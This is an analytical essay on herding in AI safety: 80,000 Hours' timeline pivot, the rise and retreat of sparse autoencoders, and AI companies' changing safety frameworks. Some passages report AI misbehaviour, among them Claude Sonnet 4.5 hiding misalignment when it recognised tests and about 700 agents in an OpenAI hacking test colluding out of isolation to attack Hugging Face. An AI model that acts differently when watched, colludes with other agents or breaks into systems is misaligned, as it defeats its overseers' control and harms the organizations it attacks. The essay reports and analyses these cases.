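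A change of leadership may also have contributed. 80,000 Hours (2025) reported that Niel Bowerman became chief executive in January 2024, at about the time these discussions would have begun. One commenter on the newcomer's post doubted that there had been a pivot and called the announcement a codification of what had long been true. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. If the commenter is right, the organization's staff changed their minds earlier and more gradually, and the organization announced its view in March 2025.

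### The reasons they gave

In its forum announcement, 80,000 Hours (2025) argued that "AGI by 2030 is plausible", which was much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It cited four things in support:

- the combined forecast on Metaculus
- an analysis by Epoch AI of what might limit the growth of AI systems
- the views of insiders at AI companies
- a report on short timelines from the research group Convergence Analysis, whose author was about to join 80,000 Hours

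The first and third are other people's opinions, so social information played a part. But 80,000 Hours didn't cite another organization's pivot or a funder's wishes.

One reader objected that the Metaculus question doesn't measure AGI in the sense that matters. An AI system could satisfy it by passing tests of coding and general knowledge, assembling a complicated model car and imitating a person in conversation. Bowerman agreed that it was a mediocre proxy, but he had included it mainly to show how far 80,000 Hours and others had shifted over the past few years. Another staff member recalled that the same forecast had been around 2056 to 2058 in March 2022.

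BlueDot (2025) explained its change of direction by saying that "o3 showed us the pace of AI progress had shifted." It then interviewed more than 50 people in AI safety about how soon dangerous AI might arrive, how costly it would be to control and how quickly it would spread. Some wanted governments to control AI development centrally, while others wanted to decentralize it and make society more resilient. BlueDot designed courses to cover this range of views. It had taught AI safety since 2022, so this was a smaller change than the one at 80,000 Hours.

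ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme was about to choose teams to build specialised AI systems, but its director, Dalrymple, thought it would probably choose none. He saw much less value in paying a dedicated team than when the programme began, because he now expected many of the abilities the team would develop to arrive soon anyway. ARIA instead focused on mathematical tools for checking AI systems and software, starting with areas such as cybersecurity where results come quickly, partly because Dalrymple now expected AI to change society sooner.

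### Organizations that stayed put

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports the effective altruism community, had access to the same evidence and colleagues. Its chief of staff replied to the announcement that CEA's approach "remains the same today", meaning that it would keep promoting the movement's general principles instead of a single cause. The chief of staff called AI risk critically important and acknowledged that the two organizations might reach different conclusions on some details. Open Philanthropy had funded both, so a shared funder can't easily explain why only one changed its approach.

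CEA may have read the evidence the same way as 80,000 Hours and still decided differently. Once 80,000 Hours stopped giving general career advice, that work became more valuable for someone else to do. This is the reverse of payoff complementarity, because one group's move gives others a reason to stay.

GovAI, an AI governance research organization, had little need to change direction. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its founders started it ten years earlier on the then speculative premise that AI would transform the world within decades. In the report, GovAI describes 2025 as its most productive research year so far and says it expects demand for its work to grow.

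AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates harms from automated systems, openly argued against the turn. In September, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that debates about AI had become polarized between extreme optimism and extreme pessimism. They take long-term risks seriously but want policy to focus on accountability rather than AGI. This is limited evidence, because AlgorithmWatch has different goals from AI safety groups and might have kept the same priorities even if it shared their timelines.

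Some organizations that changed their plans in these months gave other reasons. The Center on Long-Term Risk tries to prevent futures that contain extreme suffering. *2025 Plans* (Taylor and Cook, 2025), published in February, said the center would concentrate on building expertise and relationships with AI companies, government institutes and the rest of the AI safety community, because many promising interventions depend on those groups. The center also wanted to be known as a leader in one area of research. That would be reputational herding only if it set aside its own evidence to gain the reputation. A loose count of pivots in early 2025 would still include this change of plan.

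### Did they copy each other?

If the pivot had spread between organizations through a cascade, those that changed later should have relied on the earlier ones instead of investigating for themselves. Neither BlueDot nor ARIA cited 80,000 Hours. BlueDot made its own inquiries, although the 50 people it consulted work in the same small field and may have formed their views from the same few sources. Dalrymple compared recent models with his own earlier expectations.

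ARIA's timing is also evidence against copying. It announced its pivot in late November 2025, after forecasters had spent months moving their dates later. An organization following prevailing opinion would have been slowing down. ARIA is also the clearest case of a pivot by an organization with a different source of funding, since it is a government agency. Its views are less independent than its funding, because Dalrymple belongs to the AI safety community and relied on METR's measurements like everyone else.

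A cascade could have happened earlier, when people were forming beliefs about timelines. An online essay from early 2025 mixed evidence with opinion, citing o3's score of 25% on a very hard mathematics test, the predictions of two AI company heads, and the fact that nearly everyone the author knew who had expected long timelines had changed their mind. The essay acknowledged the potential for groupthink. If those acquaintances had all been reacting to the same test scores and company heads, their agreement added very little evidence.

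The announcement may also have influenced individuals more than organizations. 80,000 Hours suggested that readers consider whether to make "analogous updates" to their own careers or organizations. In laboratory experiments, people follow advice more readily than they copy an equally informative action, and a student choosing a career has far less evidence than ARIA. Nobody appears to have measured how many people changed careers because of the announcement, or whether they looked into timelines for themselves first.

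Many members of the community objected within hours of the announcement, whereas reputational herding predicts that people keep their doubts quiet. Organizers of university groups said they would probably stop sending students to 80,000 Hours, and others feared for its credibility if AI progress stalled. Arden Koehler, a staff member, agreed that its reputation might suffer in that case, but thought it was still right to tell people how urgent the problem seemed. Another staff member expected to "eat non-zero crow" if progress stopped.

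An organization that moves first and expects to look foolish if it is wrong does not fit Scharfstein and Stein's model well. The main reservation is that the staff were talking about their reputation with the public. If an important funder already expected AGI soon, moving could have improved the organization's standing with that funder. Open objections from outsiders also don't show whether any employees kept doubts to themselves.

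### When the forecasts lengthened

Late 2025 provided something close to a natural test of how fragile the turn to short timelines was. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026) described how excitement about reasoning models faded. Companies had hoped that training on mathematics and coding would also make models better at messier tasks, such as organizing an event, but mostly it didn't. More than two-thirds of the improvement also seemed to come from letting models think for longer, and there weren't enough chips for companies to keep increasing thinking time at the same rate.

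At the start of 2025, the Metaculus forecast implied a wait of about six and a half years for AGI. A year later, it implied a wait of nearly eight years. If the predicted date had stayed the same, the wait would have fallen to about five and a half years.

80,000 Hours changed the wording of its strategy page but not its strategy. Through January 2026, the page referred to "AGI by 2030". It now refers to AGI "within the next decade". In a footnote, 80,000 Hours says it thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, but it gives neither period more than a 50% chance. BlueDot kept growing. In 2026 it moved its headquarters to San Francisco and planned to expand from 20 staff to 50 within a year.

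This is weak evidence against an informational cascade. A cascade should break when modest contrary evidence arrives, but the test was short. By December 2025 programmers were discovering that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete substantial projects by itself, and opinion swung back. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, called his earlier episode possibly the worst-timed thing he had ever published. An organization that reviews its strategy once a year might never have had to decide how to respond to the longer forecasts.

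The evidence for longer timelines was also weaker than it looked. Wiblin's preferred measure of progress, an Epoch AI index that combines 40 benchmarks, began rising two to three times faster in September 2024 and was still doing so in mid-2026. Wiblin also concluded that longer thinking time had mattered less than people believed, which undermined one of the main reasons for the longer forecasts. Opinion about AI reversed twice in about a year while the index kept rising at the faster rate. This resembles Huang's finding that people in a changing world can switch more often than the truth does, except that here the forecasts changed while the organizations kept their direction.

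When the *AI 2027* forecasters shortened their timelines in April 2026, 80,000 Hours didn't go back to its old wording, which suggests that it doesn't simply repeat the most alarming forecast. It also broadcast Wiblin's account of why AGI might take longer. Publicising doubts about the premise of its own pivot is mild evidence against reputational herding.

### The cost of turning back

An organization may keep its strategy because switching takes a lot of money and effort, even if it no longer finds the original evidence convincing. Suppose that focusing on AGI gains 3 relative to a broad strategy if AGI arrives within ten years, and loses 1 if it doesn't. If switching took neither money nor effort, the organization should focus on AGI whenever the probability of AGI within ten years is above 25%.

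Now suppose any change of strategy lowers the organization's payoff by 0.5. The organization should then pivot only if the probability is above 37.5%, and return only if it later falls below 12.5%. After a pivot, its estimate could drop from 40% to 15% without giving it a reason to return. An observer who saw no reaction might wrongly conclude that the organization was protecting its reputation, or that its evidence had been very strong.

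80,000 Hours would probably face substantial practical obstacles if it tried to reverse its shift to AI. Only about 12 of the 38 episodes on its main podcast feed in 2024 were about AI, and it planned to raise the share to roughly 80% over two years. It also set up a video programme, and largely because of this, its audience's engagement hours in 2025 were already more than double the 2024 total by the time of its review. To go back, it would have to rebuild expertise in other subjects, win back university groups that had found other advisers, and compete with the organizations it had encouraged to fill the gap.

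This means that the organization's decision not to reverse its pivot is weak evidence about why it pivoted. Smaller decisions, such as which jobs it advertises or how much of its advice assumes AGI by 2030, would be better evidence because staff can change them easily. The new wording on the strategy page is one such decision, and it did follow the forecasts.

### Committing in advance to reverse

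After the announcement, one commenter proposed that 80,000 Hours commit to returning to its original focus if short timelines turned out to be wrong. The commitment might take effect if yearly investment in AI fell below a stated amount, or if AI systems failed to reach a stated benchmark by 2030. The commenter wanted to reassure people working on other causes that the emergency wouldn't become permanent.

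80,000 Hours had already made a looser commitment. It set a "reasonably high threshold" for changing its approach and planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong. Its strategy page still describes identifying those signs as a plan and gives no figures.

Besides offering reassurance, a specific commitment to reverse would let other organizations see how strong the evidence for the pivot was. A group that would return if the probability of AGI by 2035 fell from 50% to 45% is only just persuaded, while one that would stay until it fell to 10% is more firmly persuaded, and outsiders who see only the pivot can't tell the two apart. A commitment would also make reversing less embarrassing, because the organization would be keeping a promise. If the organization later failed to reverse as promised, that would be much better evidence that something other than timelines was keeping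 the strategy in place than the same failure without a commitment.

Choosing the trigger is difficult. If 80,000 Hours had promised to return when the Metaculus date moved back by two years, it would have had to return in January 2026, just after Claude Opus 4.5 had changed many people's minds. Investment is an unreliable trigger because it could stay high while progress stalled. Benchmarks go out of date quickly. Wiblin reported that by mid-2026 the best AI systems had reached the top of METR's scale, and METR couldn't produce harder standardised tasks fast enough.

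A better rule would require several measures to stay below their thresholds for a year or more, and would commit the organization to a public review instead of an automatic reversal. This would slow its response to real changes, which seems acceptable for an organization that would find it hard to change direction twice. However, anyone who already distrusts the organization may not be convinced by a promise to hold a review.

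### The most likely cause

There is about a 70% chance that a common shock was the main cause of the turn to short timelines. The three movers gave similar reasons connected to visible advances in AI, and none appears to have relied on another's decision. The next most likely cause, at perhaps 15%, is an informational cascade in beliefs about timelines. Reputational herding and a shared funder account for most of the remaining probability. These figures are judgements based on public statements because no study has estimated them.

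An organization that had followed the crowd would also cite o3 or METR, so those citations don't justify a higher probability for a common shock. Money is hard to rule out as a reason for BlueDot's redesign. BlueDot raised $25 million in 2025, five times as much as the year before, and its published history doesn't show whether the money came before or after the redesign. There is also some doubt about whether this was a synchronized pivot, since three organizations moved over eight months and two of them were already putting AI first.

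Dated records from inside 80,000 Hours would help most. If staff wrote down their own timelines in early 2024, before discussing a new strategy, those forecasts would show whether they independently came to expect AGI soon or converged after hearing from colleagues and company insiders.

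## The rise and retreat of sparse autoencoders

Researchers who study the inner workings of AI systems took up sparse autoencoders in 2023 and 2024 and became less enthusiastic about them in 2025. These shifts are better documented than the changes of course at 80,000 Hours, BlueDot and ARIA, because the researchers published dated experiments for and against the method, while outsiders know only what the three organizations chose to say about their reasons.

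A neural network holds whatever it is processing as a long list of numbers, called activations. Any one number tends to respond to several unrelated ideas, possibly because the network fits in more ideas than it has numbers by giving each idea its own direction. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that tries to separate those ideas. It approximates the activations **x** as a sum of learned directions:

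**x** ≈ *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + … + *z*ₘ**d**ₘ

Each direction **d** is a *feature*, and its weight *z* is how strongly that feature is present. An SAE has many more features than **x** has numbers, but training penalises it for using many at once, so nearly all the weights are zero for any given text. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and give it a label, such as "legal terminology". If this worked perfectly, they could read a network's activity as a short list of ideas, and might notice if one of them was deception.

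### How one method took over

In 2023, separate teams, including researchers at Anthropic and the AI safety company Conjecture, applied SAEs to small language models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that these teams found readable features for things like DNA sequences and legal language. In 2024, Anthropic scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI to GPT-4. Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed scaling SAEs and doing basic science on them as its two main goals, and released a large free collection of SAEs called Gemma Scope.

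Anthropic also strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which made Claude talk about the bridge constantly. Potts (2026) calls this the moment when the whole field committed fully to SAEs, in *Methodological disaster zone*, his notes to a comic song about the dispute over them. He dates the craze from 23 May 2024 to 26 March 2025, and recalls junior researchers who thought SAEs were the only conceivable approach to interpretability. Potts works on rival methods, so he is not a neutral witness.

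There seems to be no reliable count of SAE projects during the rise. For 2025, Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding* page estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time researchers worked in the area. It lists 43 outputs, including criticisms of SAEs as well as work that uses them. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, co-authored 12 of the 43. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) says its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry.

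SAEs drew criticism early. On 21 May 2024, the day Anthropic published its Claude 3 Sonnet results, scasper (2024) argued in *EIS XIII* that the results were illustrative examples and did not yet show that SAEs could compete with other tools for finding and fixing problems. The forum LessWrong featured the post, which received 157 points from readers' votes. In August, Potts wrote publicly that "the rapid convergence around SAEs seems premature to me", because SAEs had no record of empirical successes to justify it.

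The rise of SAEs meets several conditions for an informational cascade. Anthropic was a natural fashion leader, and testing the method independently was expensive. Potts estimates that the training compute alone for reproducing Gemma Scope would cost $210,000 to $350,000. A small group that couldn't afford this had to judge SAEs largely by who else was using them.

Shared tools could also explain the adoption of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) without herding. Once DeepMind had released the SAEs in Gemma Scope and people could look up features on the Neuronpedia website, each new project took less work. Suppose a student has six months for a project. With the released SAEs, she can use all six for research, while a rival method would first require four months of tool-building. Even if she progresses twice as fast with the rival method, the remaining two months would give her only as much progress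 as four months with SAEs. This is payoff complementarity, because other people's work on SAEs makes them more useful to her, and she can choose them without ignoring any evidence.

Shared tools can't explain the whole rise, because researchers were already excited in 2023, before Gemma Scope existed. A student who chose SAEs for their tools would also know that she had given up an alternative, unlike the junior researchers Potts met. Payoff complementarity and a cascade in beliefs each have perhaps a 35% chance of being the main cause of the rise. Most of the remaining probability goes to a common shock, since the early results were public and looked promising.

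### What DeepMind tested

On 26 March 2025, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025) announced that the DeepMind team was making SAE research a lower priority. The team had looked for a practical task where SAEs should have an advantage, and chose detecting harmful intent in users' prompts.

Some prompts were hard to classify because they contained *jailbreaks*, text designed to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Others were hard because they put a harmful request inside a harmless task, such as counting the words in the request. The team trained its detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, which included jailbreaks and harmless tasks that were not in the training data.

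The baseline was a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples which direction in the activations separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The team expected a detector built from a few SAE features to work better on unfamiliar prompts because it would be less able to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

The opposite happened. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and over 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. On this scale, 1 means the probe ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. A detector that used the best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Detectors with about 20 features fitted it well but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

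The SAEs also seemed to lose relevant information. When the team gave a linear probe the SAE's approximation of the activations instead of the originals, its score fell by 0.048 on unfamiliar prompts, but by less than 0.002 on familiar ones.

SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the data. In an early version, only the harmless prompts included questions, and the team noticed this because a feature for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts suspiciously well. Fixing the data probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison slightly understates how useful SAEs were.

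Smith and colleagues found the result disheartening but said it was not enough on its own to make them change direction. They also cited negative results from other groups on probing, steering and *unlearning* (removing knowledge from a model). If SAEs were a big step forward, they argued, it shouldn't be so hard to find realistic tasks where SAEs beat simple methods. They still recommended SAEs for exploring unexplained behaviour.

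### From full understanding to useful tasks

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* went further, saying the team had given up trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. *Pragmatic interpretability* means choosing a goal that would help AGI go well, finding a task on today's models that measures progress towards it, and trying the simplest methods first. The team thought it had made tactical errors in 2024 by measuring how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations instead of what people could do with the SAEs.

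Its main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in a set of safety tests, but it was good at recognising that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed this awareness by subtracting a single direction from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best direction came from comparing the model's activations on one pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better.

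Four days later, Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that if researchers know why a safety method works, they have a better chance of predicting whether it will work on very different future systems. As evidence of progress, he wrote that explaining one simple behaviour in 2022 took more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, while his team could now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. His team got this result by training new, simpler models, so it doesn't directly support SAEs.

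*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to judging interpretability methods, which take extra work, against simpler methods that don't. If researchers make this comparison, the projects that survive will be the ones that win it, whether or not they produce any understanding. This criticism is fair if the aim is understanding, but it doesn't make SAEs any better at detecting harmful prompts.

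Some researchers defended the SAE method itself. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga called the retreat an overcorrection, though he admitted that SAEs had not helped his own research at all. He thought many SAE features were still readable, and listed several untried ways to improve the method.

### SAEs in 2026

More recent evidence is mixed. Korznikov and colleagues built data from 3,200 known features and found that three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of them, even though they reconstructed the data fairly well. On real models, they compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose features or activation patterns they had held at or near random values:

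| Test | Ordinary SAEs | Partly random versions |
|---|---|---|
| How easily features can be explained | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to a model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This shows that good scores on these tests are poor evidence that an SAE has found the ideas a network really uses. It doesn't show that ordinary SAEs learn nothing, because the random versions could still learn to some extent. Another reason for doubt is that two training runs of the same SAE from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features, a figure cited in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026).

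Other work suggests that researchers wrote off SAEs too quickly for some uses. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) found that SAEs could steer a model's output about as well as a standard form of fine-tuning when their features were labelled differently. Earlier tests may have underrated SAEs because the labels were bad.

Anthropic still uses SAE features to look for worrying tendencies in its models, as its Transformer Circuits Thread described in June 2026. But even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations to interpret, and many concern things irrelevant to safety, such as syntax.

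### Why opinion turned when it did

A common shock is the best explanation for the retreat, because more than one group found the same weakness within about three months. In January 2025, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, including Potts, 2025) tested ways of detecting concepts in a model's activations and of steering its output towards them. Prompting worked best for steering, a simple average-based method was among the best for detection, and SAEs were not competitive at either. In February, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that SAE probes did not consistently beat simple ones, even when data were scarce or labels were unreliable.

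These results are less independent than they look. Kantamneni and Engels did their work under Nanda's mentorship, according to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, and he and Rajamanoharan co-authored both that paper and the DeepMind post. Wu and colleagues were at Stanford and the research group Pr(Ai)²R, but they tested Gemma Scope SAEs, including some for the same layer of the same model that DeepMind used. A flaw in Gemma Scope could therefore have affected both results. Sharing tools let researchers find problems with SAEs easily, but it also made them likely to all find the same problems.

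AxBench alone should have been enough to break a simple informational cascade. But Potts says that most negative evaluations had little effect until influential insiders criticised SAEs, and that attitudes then shifted abruptly. This looks like reputational herding, in which people don't dare agree with critics until a prestigious team does.

But readers had a good reason to trust DeepMind more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they start with odds of 3:1 that SAEs deserve their popularity. A group with a rival method would publish a negative result 80% of the time if SAEs don't deserve it and 50% of the time if they do, so its negative result lowers the odds to about 1.9:1. A team that has spent a year on SAEs would publish one 50% of the time if they don't deserve it and only 10% of the time if they do, so its negative result then lowers the odds to about 0.4:1, or a 27% chance that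 SAEs deserve their popularity. In this example, readers change their minds only when the insiders publish, even if nobody fears for their reputation.

The public record also contains too much early dissent for reputational herding to be the main cause. Critics objected before DeepMind changed direction, and LessWrong's readers rewarded scasper's post. Nanda plausibly acted as an evaluator for many junior researchers, yet two of his mentees published a negative result with his name on it before his own team announced its change. He also commented on a draft of Gao's reply. In *A Pragmatic Vision*, Google DeepMind's team thanked earlier critics, including Potts, and denied that it had changed direction to prove its usefulness to Google. A team protecting its reputation might have said the same, but it would have had less reason to describe its own errors, as this team did.

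It is harder to rule out that researchers withheld negative results. Kantamneni and colleagues remarked in February 2025 that there were surprisingly few negative results on whether SAEs help with practical tasks. Perhaps few people had run fair comparisons, or perhaps junior researchers had run them and kept the results to themselves. Records of abandoned projects from 2024 would help settle this, particularly if mentors could say why each project ended.

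Some people probably followed DeepMind's decision without weighing its reasons. agarriga met people who told him that SAEs don't work, which is a stronger claim than DeepMind made. But researchers did not abandon the method immediately. There are 43 outputs listed for 2025, although many of those projects must have begun before the March announcement. There is about a 60% chance that a common shock was the main cause of the retreat, 20% that it was a cascade and 10% that it was reputational herding.

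The favourable steering result from 2026 provides another way to test whether the retreat was a cascade. If it was, modest good news should bring some researchers back to SAEs, especially those who left without testing the method themselves.

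## How AI companies changed their safety commitments together

AI companies have changed their public safety commitments in similar ways three times since 2023. They adopted written safety frameworks, then loosened them, and in 2026 several of their leaders called for slower progress. Unlike researchers choosing an interpretability method, these companies sell competing products, so one company's promises affect what the others can promise while staying competitive.

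### Frameworks spread

A *frontier safety framework* is a company's published plan for handling severe risks from its most capable models. It lists dangerous abilities to test for, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company needs if a model has any of these abilities.

Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the US government's rules for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic said it would pause training or delay release if it became able to build stronger models before it could meet the safeguards for their level. In a footnote, it said it would not use other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for its own.

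OpenAI published a safety framework on 18 December 2023, and Google DeepMind published one on 17 May 2024. Four days later, 16 companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) and promised to publish their own. More companies had joined by February 2025.

Governments probably did most to produce this wave. Before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, its government asked the leading companies for their safety policies. Anthropic replied with *Responsible Capability Scaling*, in which it welcomed the government's support for such plans and said it wanted every frontier developer to adopt one. A summit also sets the same deadline for everyone, a common shock that is enough to explain why 16 companies signed on one day.

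Anthropic was also trying to get its rivals to copy it, a strategy it calls a "race to the top". Anthropic (2026) later credited its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". This is hard to verify because the same governments were pressing all three companies, and ARC Evals, the evaluation group that later became METR, was already developing the idea when Anthropic adopted it. Google DeepMind's framework also came eight months after Anthropic's but only days before the Seoul summit.

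Competition for recruits could have led companies to copy each other's safety commitments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says many people joined the company because of one of its responsible practices. He asks them to tell the employers they turned down about the practice, and says those employers almost always become more interested in it after a few recruits do so. A company that adopts a framework to attract staff is responding to a real benefit and need not ignore any evidence.

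But the evidence about what recruits want may be poor. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that someone who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise its practices. Rivals could therefore overestimate how much recruits care about a practice. If they also treat each recruit's explanation as independent, they double-count evidence, which can keep a herd going.

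By the summer of 2024, a large developer without a framework would have stood out. Governments and recruits would have questioned its responsibility more than its competence, so this isn't quite the reputational herding that Scharfstein and Stein describe. The pressure to conform could still lead companies to make promises they didn't intend to keep. Four developers had agreed at the British summit to let the government test their models before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of them had not yet done so. They may have agreed only for show, or the details may have taken a long time to negotiate.

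Publishing a safety framework now reveals much less about a company's motives, because the company may be doing so only to comply with the law. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the voluntary frameworks became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. There is perhaps a 55% chance that the frameworks originally spread mainly because of government pressure, and a 25% chance that they spread mainly because companies wanted to look as responsible as their rivals.

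### Frameworks loosen

For 13 months, Anthropic refused to count its rivals' models as an excuse. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of 15 October 2024 nearly reversed this position in another footnote. If a rival passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. It would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

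Six months later, on 15 April 2025, OpenAI announced a similar clause in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Critics soon objected to it, Fortune (2025) reported. Under the full *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may relax its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that a rival has developed or released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

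Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it dropped its pledge to pause whatever other companies did. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the second alone. An appendix describes two situations in which it would still delay a highly capable model:

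- If it has a significant lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has the lead.
- If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July, and version 3.4 still had an appendix on competitors.

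The second condition is a case of payoff complementarity. Suppose two companies each decide whether to delay a model. If neither delays, each has a payoff of 0. If both delay, the extra safety is worth 2 to each. If only one delays, it loses 1 and its rival gains 1.

A company in this position should delay if its rival will delay (2 rather than 1) and carry on if its rival will carry on (0 rather than −1). If it isn't sure, it should delay only if it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to delay. Two companies could therefore both abandon a plan to delay because each had become slightly less confident that the other would delay, even though neither had changed its mind about the dangers of AI or ignored any evidence.

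Now suppose a company that carries on alone gains 3 instead of 1. Whatever its rival does, each company then does better by carrying on, even though both would prefer that both delay. Promises to delay if others do aren't enough, because each company would gain by breaking its promise. The companies would need a law or some other penalty to make them delay.

Executives described the problem in similar terms. Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". It also reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

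Anthropic gave other reasons too. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results and finished only after stronger models were available. The political climate had turned against regulation, which affected every company. Some of its planned security measures might be impossible without government help.

A company that only wanted more commercial freedom could have given the same reasons. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, where careful developers stop while careless ones continue, had not yet arisen. It was responding to what it expected rivals to do, which still fits payoff complementarity but is harder for outsiders to check than a response to what rivals had already done.

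Reputation may have affected the timing. Each company could loosen its commitments with less embarrassment once the other had done so, which resembles sharing the blame. But the changes took 16 months, which is slow for a synchronized pivot, and each company had a direct interest in making them. In an informational cascade, one might expect a company to cite the other's decision as evidence that strict commitments were a mistake, and neither did. There is about a 65% chance that payoff complementarity was the main cause of the loosening.

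### The turn to pacing

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three outside organizations during badly configured tests. An employees' letter that month also addressed how fast AI should advance.

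In *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on companies to slow the pace at which they make models more capable. He linked to the employees' letter and gave two reasons for his change of view. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. He also worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet's computing equipment.

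He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied the same day that embedded evaluators were a great idea and that "we will do the same" (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). He also said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks.

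This suggests that OpenAI had its own reasons to consider slowing down but took the idea of embedded evaluators from Anthropic. OpenAI had already announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, so Amodei's essay can't have first made it slow down. The incidents are a better explanation, and Amodei asked every company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

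Embedded evaluators also make payoff complementarity easier to manage, because a company that would delay if its rivals did has to know whether they are delaying. In the first version of the two-company example, a trustworthy report that the rival has stopped is enough to make the other company stop too, but in the second version the other company continues because carrying on alone is more profitable. Amodei seems to expect some of this problem, since he says companies will need government support for certain kinds of coordination. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that this support could include limited exemptions from competition law.

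The same logic applies between countries, since American companies gain less from a joint delay if Chinese developers keep going. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei insists a slowdown must not let China overtake the US and its allies, and that he supports limits on the chips China can buy. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that China's Global Times called his plan an attempt to preserve American dominance.

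Reputation could help explain how quickly Altman agreed. Refusing to admit outside evaluators would have looked bad two months after OpenAI's agents attacked another company. But this would be herding only if OpenAI had evidence that embedded evaluators were a bad idea, and nothing public suggests it did. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic also had a possible commercial motive, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

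### What the companies did next

Other leaders responded within days. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, according to Alberto. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". However, Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back what they developed.

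Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, took a different position on 15 September, implying that the industry didn't need to slow down together. He said Meta had itself delayed a model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

The leaders' public positions are a poor guide to what their companies did:

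| Company | Its leader's position in September | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Called for slower progress | Delayed training its next model by at least six weeks |
| OpenAI | Agreed | Shelved a release planned for October |
| Google | Supported the call | Released four frontier models by 18 November |
| Meta | Implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary | Had already delayed a model |

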